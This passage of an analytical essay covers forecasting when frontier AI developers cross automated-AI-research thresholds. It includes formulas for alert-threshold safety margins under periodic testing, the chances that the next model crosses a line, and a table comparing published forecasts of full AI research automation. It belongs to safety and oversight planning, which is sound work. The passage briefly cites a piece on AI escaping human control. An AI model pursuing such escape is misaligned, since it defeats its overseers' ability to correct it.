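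The announcement comes later than the crossing. Anthropic announced its crossing nearly four months after 15 July, the date by which a crossing was already plausible according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Adding four months to the internal date of 8 months puts the announcement at 12 months. That is close to the simple public forecast of 11 months, but only because two corrections nearly cancel out. A forecaster who used 11 months could be about right on the announcement and still be three months late on the crossing.

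The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible, so anyone who wants an actual date has to add the delay they expect from deliberate slowdowns. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic likewise expects its own figures to shift if developers coordinate to slow down.

### A rate line at five times the old pace

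Suppose a developer has a speed-up of 2 and a rate threshold of 5. If the speed-up stays at 2, the developer never crosses the threshold. If the speed-up doubles every year, it crosses in log₂(5 ÷ 2) years, or about 16 months.

That date depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is uncertain. METR's plausible range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3. With the same yearly doubling, the speed-up would reach 5 in 23 months if it is now 1.3, or in 9 months if it is now 3.

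The choice of which quantity to treat as growing exponentially matters about as much. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of the speed-up caused by AI alone, 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November. If the speed-up itself grows exponentially, it doubles about once a year and reaches 5 after another 19 months. If the extra progress (the speed-up minus 1) grows exponentially instead, its rise from 0.2 to 0.7 implies a doubling every 3.3 months, and the speed-up reaches 5 after only 8 months. Both curves fit the two estimates exactly.

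A forecaster must also decide how long a period to measure the speed-up over. If the speed-up doubles every year, its average over the previous 12 months reaches 5 nearly six months after its current value does. A red line that requires the faster pace to last several months, such as OpenAI's Critical indicator, adds a similar delay.

If a forecaster gives at least half the probability to the pace leveling off below 5, the forecast has no median crossing date. The forecaster can then report only the chance of a crossing by a given deadline.

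### Whether the next model crosses

Capability rises in steps as new models arrive, so a developer can go from below a line to past it with a single model. At 14 points a year with a new model every quarter, each model gains 3.5 points, and the fifth is the first to pass a line 16 points away. It arrives in month 15, about a month after the smooth trend crosses the line, and is already 1.5 points over. Larger steps can leave even less warning. A step of 8 points, about the size of Mythos Preview's gain on Anthropic's index in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, would cover half the distance at once.

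When the current model is close to a line, the practical question is whether the next model will cross it. Suppose the current model scores 4 points below the line and the next one is due in three months. Random variation over that time and measurement error in the current model's score each have a standard deviation of 2 points, for a combined 2.8. At a slope of 14 points per year, the expected gain is 3.5 points, and the next model has a 43% chance of crossing. At 27 points per year, the expected gain is 6.75 points, and the chance is 83%.

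#### How large a safety margin should be

A developer that tests only at intervals needs an alert threshold some distance below the red line, as Google DeepMind has. The margin should cover the progress expected before the next test, plus an allowance for error. To keep the chance of an unnoticed crossing by the next test to about 10%:

margin = μT + 1.28 × √(σ²T + s²)

T is the number of years until the next test, s is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and 1.28 is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a 10% chance of a higher value. If safeguards take time to build, T should include that time. The table uses σ = 4 and s = 2.

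| Time to cover | Margin at 14 points a year | Margin at 27 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month between tests | 4 points | 5 points |
| 3 months between tests | 7 points | 10 points |
| 6 months between tests | 11 points | 18 points |
| 3 months between tests and 6 months to build safeguards | 16 points | 25 points |

A developer that gains 27 points a year and tests every six months needs a margin of 18 points, so it should already be on alert when it is 16 points from its line. If it gained 14 points a year instead, it would be about 5 points short of reaching its margin. A developer that tests every three months with a 7-point margin would have to test about every seven weeks to keep that margin if its yearly gain rose from 14 to 27 points.

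A margin set as a fixed number of points becomes too small when progress speeds up, and the faster trend may take months to confirm. The developer can reduce this risk by basing the margin on the upper end of its estimate of the slope. This will cause more false alarms, but a wide margin is easier to accept if the first response is a small step, such as more frequent testing.

### Published forecasts

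Most published forecasts concern level thresholds, but they define the level differently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

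| Forecast | Event | Method | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, METR (February 2026) | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks | Simulation with eight parameters | Median in 2032 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research (2026) | Full automation of AI research | Judgement | A little under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Clark, Hindustan Times (June 2026) | AI can build its successor without people | Judgement | 60% by the end of 2028 |
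| AI Futures Project (August 2026) | Automated coder | Growth in coding uplift, with Kokotajlo's inputs | About May 2028 |
| FutureSearch (October 2026) | Google DeepMind reports crossing an AI research threshold | Judgement based on the company's reports and related forecasts | About 31% by the end of 2027 |
| Todd, in thezvi (November 2026) | Claude leads Anthropic's research; then near-full automation | Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data | Mid-2027; plausibly the end of 2027 |
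| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | Several extrapolations and a filtered model | Probably in 2027 |

Clark and Greenblatt forecast similar events with the same deadline, so they do disagree about AI progress. Both gave their figures before METR's report on Anthropic. FutureSearch's 31%, by contrast, is compatible with a superhuman researcher existing somewhere in 2027, because it covers only Google DeepMind, which is not in the lead, and requires the company to report the crossing. For example, a 50% chance of Google DeepMind crossing by the deadline and a 62% chance of it reporting a crossing by then, if one occurred, would give 31%.

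#### The AI Futures Project's change of mind

In November the group forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. This is a harder milestone than an automated coder, yet the group's new date for it is earlier than the one Kokotajlo's August inputs give for the coder. METR's report was the largest single reason for the earlier date. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

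Its methods gave a range of dates. Extrapolating from staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028, and from Anthropic's automation levels, late 2027. A trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. The earliest date, February 2027, came from the AI Futures Model after the group kept only the simulated futures that matched an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026.

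The February date deserves the least weight. The model's probability of such a speed-up was under 4%, so the filter keeps only its most extreme futures, and those may have matched the speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. The group has not firmly concluded why the original model was wrong.

The other dates agree better, but they are not independent. Most rely on what has happened inside Anthropic during the past year, so if METR overestimated the acceleration, several would be too early. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

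#### The slower forecast from METR

Kwa's median of 2032 is about five years later than the group's, partly because he deliberately assumed that AI never automates the last few tasks, that automated work cannot make up for slow human work, and that choosing better experiments brings no separate gain. He also built the model before the acceleration of 2026 was clear, and describes most of its inputs as educated guesses. The date depends most on how quickly automation follows capability and how fast new ideas become harder to find.

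Kwa could not test the model on past data because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Even so, he expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The conservative assumptions therefore push the projected date back by years rather than decades.

#### Extrapolating the automation data

The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line and a logistic curve through these figures give very different dates. On the straight line, the share rises by about 25 percentage points every six months and reaches half in February 2027 and 90% in late 2027. On the logistic curve, it passed half in October 2026 and reaches 90% in February 2027. Todd's dates are closer to those from the straight line.

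People still supervise the work Claude leads, so even a share of 100% would not mean that Claude had replaced the staff. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy is the next level up on Anthropic's scale, and the company has not found it in any area of its research. There is therefore no trend toward full autonomy to extrapolate yet.

OpenAI's task data imply a later date. A logistic curve through its agents' success rates on two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and October reaches 90% in early 2028 and 99% in mid-2029. The projection for four-to-eight-hour tasks also reaches 90% in early 2028, but both projections cover only tasks that take a day or less.

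Anthropic plans to publish its automation measure regularly, so readers will soon be able to check the two curves for Claude against new figures. A figure near 50% for February 2027 would favour the straight line, and one near 90% would favour the logistic curve, unless a deliberate slowdown changes the trend first.
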